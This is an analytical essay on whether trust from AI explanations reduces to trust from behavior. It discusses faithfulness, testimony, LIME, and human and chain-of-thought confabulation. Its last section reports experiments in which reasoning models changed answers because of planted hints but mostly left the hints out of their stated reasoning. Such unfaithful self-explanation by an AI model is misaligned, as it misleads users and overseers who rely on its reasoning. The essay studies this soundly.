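# Does trust based on an AI's explanations reduce to trust based on its observed behavior?

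## Two grounds for trusting an AI system

People now use AI systems to read medical scans, score loan applications and answer questions outside their own expertise. They often cannot check an answer, so they have to decide how far to trust it. One person may trust a system because it has given good answers so far, another because she has learned how it reaches its answers and thinks the method is sound. Explainable AI, the research field that builds tools to show why a system produced a given output, grew partly out of the hope that this kind of understanding would lead people to trust AI systems.

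An explanation is itself an output of the system or of a tool attached to it, and either can get it wrong. Some therefore suspect that trust based on explanations is only a form of trust based on observed behavior (the reduction claim). Much of the vocabulary for this question comes from Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg's *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They thought that researchers on explainable AI talked constantly about trust but rarely defined it.

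### Vulnerability, contracts and warrant

In a simple definition from sociology, A trusts B if A believes that B will act in A's best interest and accepts vulnerability to what B does. Trust lets people anticipate the behavior of another person or an AI system when they cannot be certain of it. Trust therefore requires risk, so the user must regard some outcome as bad for her and think that it could happen. A loan officer who relies on an automated credit score is vulnerable in this sense, because a wrong score can leave the bank with a borrower who defaults. The applicant is vulnerable too, since she may be refused a loan that she deserves. Someone who already knows the answer and asks the system out of curiosity is not trusting it.

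This rules out a good deal of research. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues reviewed ERASER, a collection of seven language datasets that researchers use to study explanations, and judged that only two or three of the tasks required enough effort and had enough at stake for the question of trust to arise.

Following the philosopher Katherine Hawley, the four authors also hold that a person always trusts a system to do something specific, which they call a contract. Giving correct diagnoses is one contract, and treating applicants of different races alike is another. A system can deserve trust under one contract but not the other. For example, the psychologist Robert Hoffman, whom they quote, is sure that his word processor will cope with a simple document and equally sure that it will crash on a long one.

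Even "being correct" is a rather specific contract. Suppose a credit-scoring model answers yes-or-no questions and is right only half the time, no better than chance, but its mistakes follow a pattern: it does well on some groups of applicants and badly on others. An explanation that reveals the pattern doesn't make the model more accurate, but the user now knows when to rely on it and when to ignore it. The paper uses this case to show how an explanation can create grounds for trust. But the case is slightly awkward for anyone who wants to treat understanding as a special ground for trust, because a table of test results split by group would have helped the user just as much.

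A system is trustworthy under a contract if it is capable of keeping to it. Trust is an attitude of the user, trustworthiness is a property of the system, and either can exist without the other. The authors call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. To see whether that is so, one asks what would happen if somebody changed the system's ability to uphold the contract: warranted trust would change with it. (They also turn the question into a protocol for experiments.)

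Their example is a user who trusts a system because it has an attractive interface. Well-funded systems tend to have both attractive interfaces and accurate models, so the interface is a fair sign of quality. But if an engineer made the model worse without changing the interface, this user would trust it as much as before, while a user whose trust came from the model's performance would trust it less. The first user's trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model is excellent and never fails.

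Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, point out that trust and trustworthiness both come in degrees, and that the definition's causal link between them does not settle how much trust is right. A physician's trust in a diagnostic system could rise and fall with the system's quality and still always be far too high.

### Trust from reasoning and trust from behavior

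Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues then ask what can cause warranted trust, and illustrate their answer with two doctors. One seems trustworthy because she cites respected studies to support her claims, and the other because he has a long history of correct diagnoses.

The doctor who cites studies illustrates intrinsic trust, the kind a person gains from a system's reasoning. The user must understand the system's true reasoning process, and that process must match her prior idea of good reasoning on the task. A layperson may be able to follow every step of a small decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer) and still gain no intrinsic trust, because she doesn't know which questions an expert would ask. The prior idea can be modest. A user might only insist that no judgment about a text should depend on how many commas it contains. Her understanding can also be incomplete.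 The patient doesn't need to be able to read the studies, as long as she can tell that they are respectable and agree with what the doctor says.

Comprehension may be the harder condition to meet, for reasons that have little to do with the user's education. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) models explanation as a search through a network of knowledge. In that model, an explanation can fail even when knowledge is complete, communication is perfect and both sides want the same thing. An explainer who knows more may also find it harder to convey an insight. The model is idealized, but the result gives some reason to doubt that better tools will remove every obstacle.

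Extrinsic trust is trust that a person gains from a system's observed behavior, as with the doctor who has the long record. Its two conditions are that the system and the evaluation scheme are both trustworthy. An evaluation scheme is trustworthy if only a system capable of upholding the contract could pass it. The paper lists three sources of evaluation.

Extrinsic trust can come from experts, deployment data or test sets. In the first case, a specialist examines the system's reasoning or its behavior, and a layperson relies on the verdict. The layperson's trust is extrinsic even if the specialist understood the reasoning perfectly, because the layperson has understood nothing about the system. Whether she should believe the specialist is a question about trust between people. Deployment data, meaning the system's results in actual use, are the most realistic evidence, but nobody controls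 which cases turn up, and often nobody knows the correct answers. The designers of a test set know the answers and choose the cases, so they can test for one contract, for instance by comparing performance on two large and varied groups of people of different races. However, a test set seldom resembles the cases that the system will meet in use.

Anyone who relies on deployment data or test sets must assume that the data are accurate and representative, that conditions have not changed since the data were collected, and that the score measures what the contract requires. The last assumption can fail even when everyone is careful. Fairness, for example, has several formal measures, each of which captures a different part of what people mean by the word, and no system can satisfy all of them at once.

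Extrinsic trust always depends on generalizing from cases someone has examined to future cases, so people understandably want to look at the reasoning instead. Jacovi and his co-authors conclude that explanation "seems to be uniquely positioned" to cause intrinsic trust in general users, because test results and the word of an authority can produce only extrinsic trust.

Ferrario and Loi think of trust as reliance with little or no monitoring, and they argue that explanations do not contribute to a user's own trust in an AI system. Explanations may instead support the public's trust in the user and the system as a pair. For example, a patient can trust a physician who works with an AI system partly because the physician does not trust the system completely and keeps checking it.

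The explainability-trust hypothesis is the looser belief that explanations make people trust AI more. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments with users, finds that many studies assume the hypothesis and that tests of it have given mixed results. These results are weaker evidence against explanations than they may seem, because a good explanation can reveal a fault that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, which should lower the user's trust.

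### What people offer as explanations

Researchers use the word "explanation" for things that have little in common except their purpose. Some models are simple enough to read, so the model is its own explanation. This soon stops being true as such models grow. Ferrario and Loi remark that a decision tree with a thousand nodes is arguably no more interpretable than other models.

When nobody can interpret a model's inner workings, a separate tool can compute feature-importance scores by changing parts of the input and measuring how the output changes. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that rates the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive. The tool marks the words that most influenced the rating, but the reader still has to guess whether the classifier treated "Mexican"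 as a country or as a type of food.

Language models, the text-producing systems behind today's chatbots, can explain their answers in words. A self-explanation is the model's own account of why it gave an answer. A chain of thought is the step-by-step text the model writes before its final answer. The order matters because an answer can depend on text only if the text comes before it.

Finally, researchers can describe a model's internal mechanisms. They search the numerical states inside the network for concepts that a human would recognize, and the more careful researchers then change a state on purpose to see whether the answer changes. Without that step, the description can mislead. A network that labels a photograph of a cat as a carnivore may well have an internal state that corresponds to whiskers but not use it to choose the label.

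Two distinctions apply to all of these. The first, from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), is between faithful and plausible explanations. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer, and plausible if people find it convincing. If engineers attach a text generator to a classifier and train the generator on explanations written by people, it will learn to write reasons that sound right to people, but those reasons may have nothing to do with how the classifier produces its predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who reads such an explanation beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and takes it for the basis of the prediction. For her, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

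Intrinsic trust requires a faithful explanation, one that reflects the model's true reasoning, so a merely plausible explanation cannot supply it. Readers cannot see the difference. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that anyone able to judge whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also think that a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found, because any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. If they are right, users can only approximate the understanding that intrinsic trust requires.

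The other distinction is between explanation and justification. An explanation, in the strict sense, is an account of why the system gave its answer, while a justification is an account of why the answer is correct, whatever process produced it. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues express the difference as two questions, "why did this behavior manifest?" and "why is this behavior correct?" Suppose that a program labels a photograph as a spider because it is responding to the web in the background. The web is then the explanation for the label. The animal's eight legs are a good justification for it, but they don't help predict what the program will do with a photograph of an empty web.

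Designers have had reasons to prefer justifications. According to the literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), many early expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules) explained themselves by listing the rules they had applied. This proved inadequate, and developers began to supply arguments for the decision instead, which researchers said led to better adoption. The review adds that relying too much on justification can turn into persuasion. Tim Miller, who co-wrote the 2021 account, had been more accepting of persuasion in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He wrote that if the purpose of an explanation is to generate trust, convincing the listener could in some cases matter more than giving her the true cause, and that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better when the aim is to get her to act in some positive way. He noted that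 the explainer's goal then differs from the listener's, which is to understand the decision.

### A doctor can cite studies insincerely

The case of the doctor who cites studies now looks less straightforward, because citing studies is a behavior, just as her colleague's diagnosing is, and a fraud could do it too. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces this problem to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor.

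Goldman argues that what a listener learns about a speaker can make a massive difference to whether she should believe him. He imagines a listener resting in a parked car with her eyes closed while someone nearby names the make and color of each passing car. She has some reason to believe the speaker until she opens her eyes and sees that he is wearing a blindfold. She then loses that reason, even though his descriptions haven't changed.

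The patient can check whether the cited studies exist, whether other doctors respect them and whether they support the diagnosis. If they do, she has a decent reason to accept this diagnosis, however the doctor reached it. But she has checked only a justification, and the doctor may have followed a hunch and looked up the references afterwards. The citations would then be a post-hoc rationalization, that is, reasons offered for an answer they did not produce. The difference will matter to the next patient, because a doctor who works from the literature will probably do so again, whereas a doctor who collects references to support hunches may find some for a wrong hunch as well.

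Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues use this doctor to illustrate intrinsic trust, but they describe her as citing studies to justify her claims, so their example relies on a justification. The flaw is more in the example than in their definition, which requires the true reasoning, but it shows how easily a justification can be mistaken for that reasoning.

The same doubt applies to AI systems. *Trust Explanations to Do What They Say* points out that automated explanations come from algorithms, so trust in the explanations is itself desirable only if it is warranted. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) adds that the user has to trust the developer to provide explanations that represent how the system really works. A user who finds the displayed reasoning excellent still needs some ground for believing that it produced the answer. If her best ground is that explanations from this source have proved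 accurate before, she is relying on a track record, like the patient of the other doctor.

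## The argument that an explanation is one more behavior

If a user's best ground for believing a system's explanations is their track record, the reduction claim looks plausible. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Trust that comes from an explanation is warranted only if the explanation is faithful.
2. The user sees the explanation, not the reasoning.
3. The only evidence that the explanation is faithful is how such explanations have fared when people tested them.
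4. That evidence is extrinsic, because it consists of observed behavior.

If all this is true, trust from explanations is extrinsic as well.

Premise 1 follows almost directly from the definition of warranted trust, because an explanation that had nothing to do with the system's reasoning could look just as good after the system got worse. Someone who only wants to know whether one particular answer is right is an exception. She can rely on a justification, like the patient who looks up her doctor's studies. But trust in a system has to extend to answers she cannot check. Some experiments measure how often explanations fail the condition in premise 1 by giving reasons that did not produce the model's answers, and others test whether readers' trust falls when that happens.

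Premise 2 holds for a classifier with a separate text generator attached, but not for a decision tree small enough to read, because a user who reads the tree sees the reasoning itself. It is less clear whether the premise holds for chains of thought. If a model uses the text to reach its answer, a reader sees at least part of the reasoning. Researchers test whether a model does this by altering the text and checking whether the answer changes.

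Premise 3 is the most open to objection because of the word "only". A user may know how engineers built the explanation tool, which is not a test result. She may also be able to check an explanation herself, for instance by changing the factor it cites and running the system again. So it matters what researchers' tests of explanations measure, and how many explanations a user can check without trusting their source.

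Premise 4 counts very different observations as behavior, though it looks like a matter of definition. A researcher who changes a state inside a network and sees the answer change has observed behavior, but she has also learned something about the mechanism. The hard cases are systems that reason differently but behave alike in every test, because we can't distinguish them by their answers alone.

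### Relying on a specialist's word

The account that introduced intrinsic trust offers the argument some support. As Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues define the terms, a layperson who relies on a specialist's inspection of a system's reasoning gains only extrinsic trust. A user who relies on an explanation tool is in a similar position, because she has to accept the tool's description of that reasoning. If she cannot get intrinsic trust through a competent person who has studied the system, it is hard to see how she could get it through software.

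However, the specialist may have given the patient only a verdict on the system. Suppose the specialist instead tells her that the system judges a mole by its border and ignores the ruler beside it in the photograph. She can then judge whether this is a sensible way to diagnose a mole, which approval alone would not have let her do. If the description is true, she seems to meet both conditions for intrinsic trust, because she understands the system's true reasoning and it matches her idea of good reasoning. The definition does not require her to have evidence that the description is true.

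This is because the four authors classify trust by its causes. Suppose two patients read the same description of two different systems. The description is accurate for one system, but the other's marketing department made it up. The patients have the same evidence and trust their systems equally. If engineers damaged the reasoning of the accurately described system, its explanations would change and its patient might notice. If they did the same to the other system, its patient would keep reading the same reassuring text. Only the patient with the accurate description has warranted trust, though she cannot tell that it is accurate.

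Premises 3 and 4 are about the user's evidence, so they don't by themselves settle what kind of trust she has. The argument also needs the assumption, roughly, that her trust is only as good as her evidence for its source. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018), a paper about when scientists may believe computer simulations, discusses the similar principle that a method can justify a belief only if something justifies the method. This principle is false according to Goldman's process reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer knows that the process is reliable. On this theory, a boy who learns from an algebra textbook that 2 + 2 = 4 doesn't need to investigate algebra first for his belief to be justified.

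Durán and Formanek reinstate the principle for simulations because scientists demand reasons for believing in their methods. A patient with a suspicious mole has at least as much cause to demand such reasons, so the assumption seems fair here.

### Dependence, redundancy and projection

Even with that assumption, the conclusion that trust from explanations is "only" trust from behavior is ambiguous. It could mean that no one should believe explanations without behavioral evidence (dependence), that explanations add no information beyond past behavior (redundancy), or that they support predictions about untested conditions no better than past behavior does (projection).

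The four premises support dependence at most, and dependence does not entail redundancy or projection. Suppose a car has started every morning for six years, and tonight its fuel gauge reads empty. The driver believes the gauge because it has been right before, so her belief depends on a track record. But she learns something from the reading that she could not learn from six years of successful starts, so redundancy is false in this case. She also predicts from the reading that the car will soon stop, which it has never done. If she is right to rely on the gauge, projection is false too.

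The driver is still extrapolating from the past when she trusts the gauge, because its earlier readings are part of the car's past behavior. But tonight's reading is new information, and she uses the past record to judge how far to trust it. If she also knows that the gauge uses a float in the tank, she has some reason to believe it at fuel levels she has never seen.

The same holds for the program that labels a photograph as a spider because it responds to the web. Suppose that every spider in the test set sits in a web and that the program gets every picture right. Its record is equally consistent with looking for webs and with looking for eight legs. A user with good reason to believe the explanation can predict that the program will mistake an empty web for a spider, even if nobody has tested it on one. Her reason for believing the explanation may come entirely from tests of the same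 explanation tool on other programs.

To make this prediction, the user no longer needs to assume that the program will do as well on new pictures as on old ones, but she does have to assume that the tool is as accurate on this program as it was on others. That is an improvement only if the tool's record covers this case better than the program's record covers empty webs, which will vary from tool to tool. The projection claim could therefore turn out to be true of many explanations, but it would need separate evidence.

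### A thousand audited answers

An explanation can depend on a track record and still add to it. In an invented example, a hospital audits 1,000 answers from a diagnostic system and finds 900 of them correct. The auditors also mark each explanation as good if it cites a medically relevant factor and bad if it doesn't. The explanation is good in 810 of the 900 correct cases and in 30 of the 100 wrong ones.

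| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Chance that the answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 810 | 30 | 96.4% |
| Bad explanation | 90 | 70 | 56.3% |
| All cases | 900 | 100 | 90% |

If new cases resemble the audited ones, a doctor should give a new answer from this system a 90% chance of being correct before she reads the explanation. A good explanation raises that chance to 96.4% (810 out of 840), and a bad one lowers it to 56.3% (90 out of 160).

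Calculating with odds gives the same result. The odds that an answer is correct start at 9 to 1. Good explanations accompany 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so a good explanation triples the odds to 27 to 1. Bad explanations accompany the other 10% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, so a bad explanation divides the odds by seven, which leaves them at 9 to 7.

The difference helps the doctor find errors. If the doctor asks a colleague to review every case with a bad explanation, the colleague will review 160 cases in a thousand and find 70 of the 100 errors. A colleague who reviewed 160 cases picked at random would find 16 on average.

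Now suppose that wrong answers came with good explanations as often as correct ones did, 90% of the time. Of the 900 good explanations, 810 would then accompany correct answers, and the chance that an answer was correct would stay at 90% whether its explanation was good or bad. A doctor who read the explanations one by one could find them as sensible as before. She would need the audit to discover that they didn't help her tell correct answers from wrong ones.

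In the example, dependence is true because nobody could know that a good explanation triples the odds without checking past cases. But redundancy is false, because the explanation separates the safer answers from the riskier ones, while the record of answers alone gives every new answer the same 90% chance of being right. A defender of redundancy could reply that the doctor might have separated them by some simpler sign, such as the system's confidence score. The explanation might then add little. Only measurements on real systems can settle how much it adds beyond the score.

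The explanations in the example need not be faithful. The system might usually be right on clear scans, and a separate text generator might usually find something relevant to mention on those same scans. The generator's text would then be a good sign of a correct answer without describing how the system reached it. The doctor's trust would resemble that of the user impressed by an attractive interface, because the explanations could stay the same while the answers got worse. The figures also all come from one hospital's past cases, so they cannot show what would happen after the hospital bought a new scanner.

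### Believing a machine and believing a person

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about testimony, their term for learning from what other people say. David Hume thought that we may believe other people because experience has shown that their reports tend to match the facts. In a passage quoted in *Testimony* (Gelfert, 2018), he also called reasoning from testimony "necessary to human life" and thought that no other kind of reasoning was more common or more useful.

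Thomas Reid, another eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, held that a hearer needs no such record. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Reid thought that God or nature had disposed people to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them, and had given them some sense of when a speaker is untrustworthy. A hearer may therefore believe what she is told unless she has a reason to doubt it.

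The modern philosopher C. A. J. Coady added an objection to Hume. To confirm what Alice told me, I may have to ask Bill, and then I need someone to vouch for Bill. Nobody has time to verify enough history or medicine in person to establish that people are generally reliable. According to Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*, Coady concluded that testimony is an irreducible source of knowledge, in many ways on a par with perception and memory.

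Hume's position corresponds to dependence but doesn't lead to redundancy, which makes the comparison with AI helpful. The encyclopedia gives the example of a friend who says he has a new puppy. On a view like Hume's, you believe him because people, or this friend in particular, have usually told you the truth, but you couldn't have learned about the puppy from that record alone. Similarly, someone who trusts an AI system's explanations only on the evidence of past behavior can still learn something new from them.

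Reid's position is much harder to apply to AI. Even if nature disposes people to be honest, it does not do the same for software, and a developer may have trained a text generator to sound right to people whether or not its account is true. A closer parallel is an example the encyclopedia takes from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. You see aliens drop a notebook, written in what appears to be English, and you read in it that tigers have eaten some of their friends. You have no particular reason to doubt this, but most people would say you have no good reason to believe it either. The comparison is a little unfair to language models, which learn from human writing and pass on a great deal of accurate information. That is a reason to believe what they write about subjects such as tigers, but it is little evidence that they can report how they reached an answer.

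Coady's objection to Hume is also much weaker when applied to AI explanations. People depend on testimony for nearly everything they know, so they can hardly check it without relying on more testimony. AI explanations are a far narrower practice, and researchers can test them by running the system on altered inputs, without trusting anything it says. An ordinary user will have to believe the researchers, but their testimony is human testimony.

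The most useful position here may be local reductionism, a narrower descendant of Hume's view; Elizabeth Fricker is one of its best-known defenders. On this view, a hearer needs reasons to believe this speaker on this subject and this occasion, and must monitor him for signs that what he says is false. The equivalent for explanations would be evidence about a particular explanation tool, applied to a particular kind of system and input.

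Monitoring is more of a problem. Critics of local reductionism cite psychological research suggesting that people are bad at spotting false testimony. People will probably do no better with a language model, which can write fluently and confidently whether or not its explanation is faithful. But a user can monitor a model by experimenting on it in a way she can't with a person. She can ask it the same question a hundred times in separate conversations, with one detail changed, and check whether the answers change as its explanation implies they should.

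The comparison fails completely for tools that compute feature-importance scores, because nobody is speaking. Such a tool is more like the fuel gauge, so it makes sense to ask what it measures.

### Contracts for explanations

*Trust Explanations to Do What They Say* accepts that trust in an explanation needs its own warrant, and adds that such trust also needs its own contract, because "to explain" is too vague a task to test. A user should trust a tool only to provide the particular kind of explanation that its developers promised.

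One of the paper's examples is a recourse tool, which identifies what people would have to change to get a different decision. Suppose the tool's output is that a rejected loan applicant would have qualified with $5,000 less debt. The tool fulfills its contract if the bank's model approves her after she pays off the $5,000. She should not rely on it to show which factors mattered most in the original decision, or whether the model contains errors. Likewise, she should not rely for recourse on a tool that summarizes predictions as simple rules.

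The applicant is vulnerable to the explanation itself because, if it is wrong, she may spend a year paying off a debt that made no difference. Her trust in the tool therefore meets the same definition as the bank's trust in the credit score.

The paper criticizes developers for rarely writing such contracts. It discusses SHAP, which divides responsibility for a prediction among the input's features, and counterfactual explanations, which describe a change in the input that would have led to a different outcome. The papers that introduced these methods analyzed their mathematical properties but did not make clear what a good explanation was or when people should use one. Critics then objected that the methods did not help users enough in deciding what to do, but it was hard to say whether this was a failure, because the inventors had not clearly promised such help.

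This proposal breaks up premise 1, because "faithful" no longer names a single property that an explanation must have before anyone can trust it. The recourse tool can keep its contract perfectly while revealing very little about how the bank's model works. But a tool keeps or breaks its contract when people use it, so dependence still holds, and the necessary tests become easier to design.

### Reliability without transparency

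If an explanation needs tests before anyone should believe it, one might prefer to test the answers and ignore the explanation. Medicine offers some support for this. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for many decades before anyone discovered how it works, and researchers are still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. Relying on plausible explanations has also harmed patients. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that less drastic operations worked as well. Where knowledge of causes is this incomplete, a patient may be better off with a diagnostic system that has passed careful trials than with a less accurate one whose reasoning she can follow.

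However, this argument is about what trust requires, while the reduction claim is about what explanations provide. An explanation can tell a person something even if she doesn't need it to trust. Trials are also better evidence than an ordinary track record, because their designers choose the patients and the comparison to answer a particular question.

The most developed philosophical version of the view is computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek proposed for simulations as a variant of Goldman's theory. *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) extends it to machine learning. A person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that its outputs are true most of the time. She does not need to see how it works. Durán treats reliability as a propensity, or what the algorithm would usually do across an appropriate range of cases, so it is "not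 merely a matter of track record". People have to estimate it from several kinds of indicator.

Some of Durán's indicators are technical, such as error rates and validation against data from earlier patients. Others concern scientific practice, including the expertise of the algorithm's builders and the connection between its categories and accepted theory. The rest are social, such as whether other researchers have replicated and debated the results. He compares this to trusting a microscope, which people do because its makers applied the laws of optics, the observer knows what she is looking for, and other scientists are competent to dispute what she reports.

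This sort of evidence can be available before a system has much of a record. The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine whose faulty software gave patients overdoses. Its developers had tested the software poorly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no independent safety mechanism to catch software errors. Durán counts these as indicators of unreliability, and an inspector could have noticed them before the first accident.

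Durán's main example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang developed in 2016 to classify people as criminals or non-criminals from more than 1,850 ID photographs. It scored about 0.95 on a standard measure of predictive accuracy. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result was not just due to overfitting. Durán still denies that the network's output can justify believing that a person is a criminal, because being a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network has no connection to what is known about them. He also thinks transparency would not have helped, because it would be circular to justify an output by pointing to the functions that produced it.

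The example seems to work against that last point. Durán can reject the network because he knows that it assesses people by their faces and has good grounds for thinking that this is the wrong basis. His understanding of the network's reasoning is very rough, but it is enough to show that the reasoning doesn't match a prior idea of good reasoning, which is how Jacovi and his co-authors would describe a lack of intrinsic trust. Durán concedes in a footnote that a supporter of explanation tools could argue this. If that argument is right, computational reliabilism uses some understanding of the system and is not a purely behavioral alternative.

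Computational reliabilism also challenges the idea that behavioral evidence is sufficient by itself. Durán and Formanek require the sources of reliability to be reliable in turn. For instance, a simulation of how neighborhoods become segregated is untrustworthy if its starting positions come from a random-number generator that doesn't produce random numbers. They admit they cannot say where this chain of checks ends. A test set has the same problem, because somebody has to judge whether its cases resemble future ones, and the scores alone are not enough to judge that. According to Durán, IBM's Watson for Oncology succeeded in the American market, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its outputs matched the local doctors' best diagnoses. Predicting such a failure would require knowing something about how the system worked or how medicine differs between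 countries.

So if trust from explanations counts as extrinsic merely because it depends on tests, trust from tests could equally be called a form of trust from understanding. Dependence alone does not reduce either kind of trust to the other.

### Explanations that are only approximately true

Another objection to explanation tools, often aimed at the popular tool LIME, is that their output is no better than post-hoc rationalization. In an example Durán uses, an algorithm predicts that a patient has the flu, and LIME marks sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's record and collects the algorithm's prediction for each. It then fits a simple formula to these predictions, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original, and takes the explanation from that formula.

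The algorithm, which may be a network with millions of connections, does not use this formula, and for some patients the two will give different predictions. Critics conclude that the explanation describes a different process from the one that made the prediction. If premise 1 requires complete faithfulness, LIME cannot provide a ground for warranted trust.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, replies that critics expect too much. It argues that even an approximate explanation can improve a doctor's functional understanding of a system, make the doctor and system more accurate together, and help the doctor justify her decisions.

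Philosophy of science offers a way to defend this reply. Scientists learn much from models they know to be partly false. The ideal gas law assumes that gas molecules take up no room and do not attract one another. No real gas is like that, but a student who learns the law understands something true about why the pressure in a sealed can rises when she heats it. The law makes the important relation easier to see by leaving out forces that matter little under ordinary conditions. LIME's formula may do the same for the flu prediction. It describes the network falsely, but it can still correctly show that a similar patient without the headache would have received a different prediction.

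This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an explanation must copy the system's reasoning to teach us anything. It also fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees. But physicists know from measurement roughly at what pressures and temperatures the gas law breaks down. A doctor who reads a LIME explanation seldom knows how much another patient can differ from the present one before the formula misleads her. Someone would have to find out by comparing the formula's predictions with the algorithm's, so even on this defense, trust in the explanation depends on the algorithm's observed behavior.

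LIME's explanations depend even more on observed behavior, because they consist entirely of summaries of how the algorithm responds to altered inputs. They still add information because the behavior they summarize is new. The hospital's records may contain no patient who differs from this one only in having no headache, but LIME can make up such a patient and observe how the algorithm responds.

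## Stated reasons that did not produce the answer

Under premise 1, only a faithful explanation can support warranted trust. The doctor who looks up references for a hunch knows that her explanation is unfaithful, but an explanation can be unfaithful without anyone being dishonest. Psychologists showed this in people decades before anyone tested language models for it.

### Sincere people with the wrong reasons

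Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe an experiment in which passersby judged several articles of clothing laid out in a row. They strongly favored whichever article was furthest to the right, although the experimenters had put the articles in random order. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the experimenters asked whether position might have had an effect.

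The experiment is part of Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), which argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments, and that they explain their choices using general theories about what causes what. A shopper might say she likes a coat for its fabric because she believes that good fabric makes people like coats and that a place at the end of a row doesn't. If the real cause is plausible and easy to notice, her explanation will be correct, but only because her theory happens to fit the case. A stranger with the same theory could have explained her choice equally well, and perhaps a language model could too, since it has learned from human writing which reasons people usually give.

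Nisbett and Wilson also reviewed studies in which people's behavior changed but their reports did not. In one, people with a phobia of snakes looked at slides of snakes while listening to a steady beat they took for their own heartbeat. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than did people who had heard the same sounds but thought them meaningless. Presumably the steady beat had persuaded them that they were less afraid than they had thought. Yet when the experimenters asked how frightened of snakes they were, they did not report being less afraid.

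*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who cite the clothing experiment against introspection have mistaken what introspection is supposed to observe. One could say, for example, that the shopper was right that she liked the fabric and wrong only about what made her like it. That may be a good defense of introspection, but her explanation was still wrong, because she was answering a question about causes.

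The clothing experiment also cannot show that any particular shopper was wrong about their reasons, because some would have chosen the same article wherever it lay. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect this error in individuals. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. With three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to give the participant the photograph they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

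Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when their comments in later interviews are included. Some gave reasons that could not have produced their choice, such as dark hair when the woman they had pointed to was blond. Others gave reasons that fitted only the original face, so their explanations still partly reflected the real choice. According to the British Psychological Society, Johansson said the interviews ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the swaps but been afraid to say so. Futility Closet's *Choice Blindness* (2021) describes a similar result from a later test with jam in a supermarket.

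Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found them as confident, detailed and emotional as the others, so a listener would have had no warning from the way people spoke. When there was no swap, people were looking at the face they had chosen, and what they said about it may well have been true. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading on which even these explanations are suspect, but their experiment doesn't show that.

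### Planting the cause

Researchers use a similar test on language models. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice chemistry question with B. The researcher asks the question again, but adds that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. She has picked a wrong answer so that the model is unlikely to arrive at it just by thinking harder. If the model now answers D, the hint has probably changed its answer, and she checks whether the chain of thought mentions the professor. If it contains only chemistry, it has left out a probable cause of the new answer.

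Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, in which the correct option in a prompt was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, two early chatbot models, often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the position, much as happened with the clothes.

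*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) applied the test to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. These figures are as reported in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and run.

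Young used 498 questions from a broad academic test and a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints. The five hints that consisted of added text changed the answer 10,276 times, or about a third of the time. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. The chain of thought did so in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge the hints more often.

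The kind of hint and the method of counting both mattered a great deal. Young's second procedure accepted any chain of thought that contained certain telltale phrases and sent the rest to a panel of three other models.

| What the hint told the model | Changed answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
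| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question listed this answer as the key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
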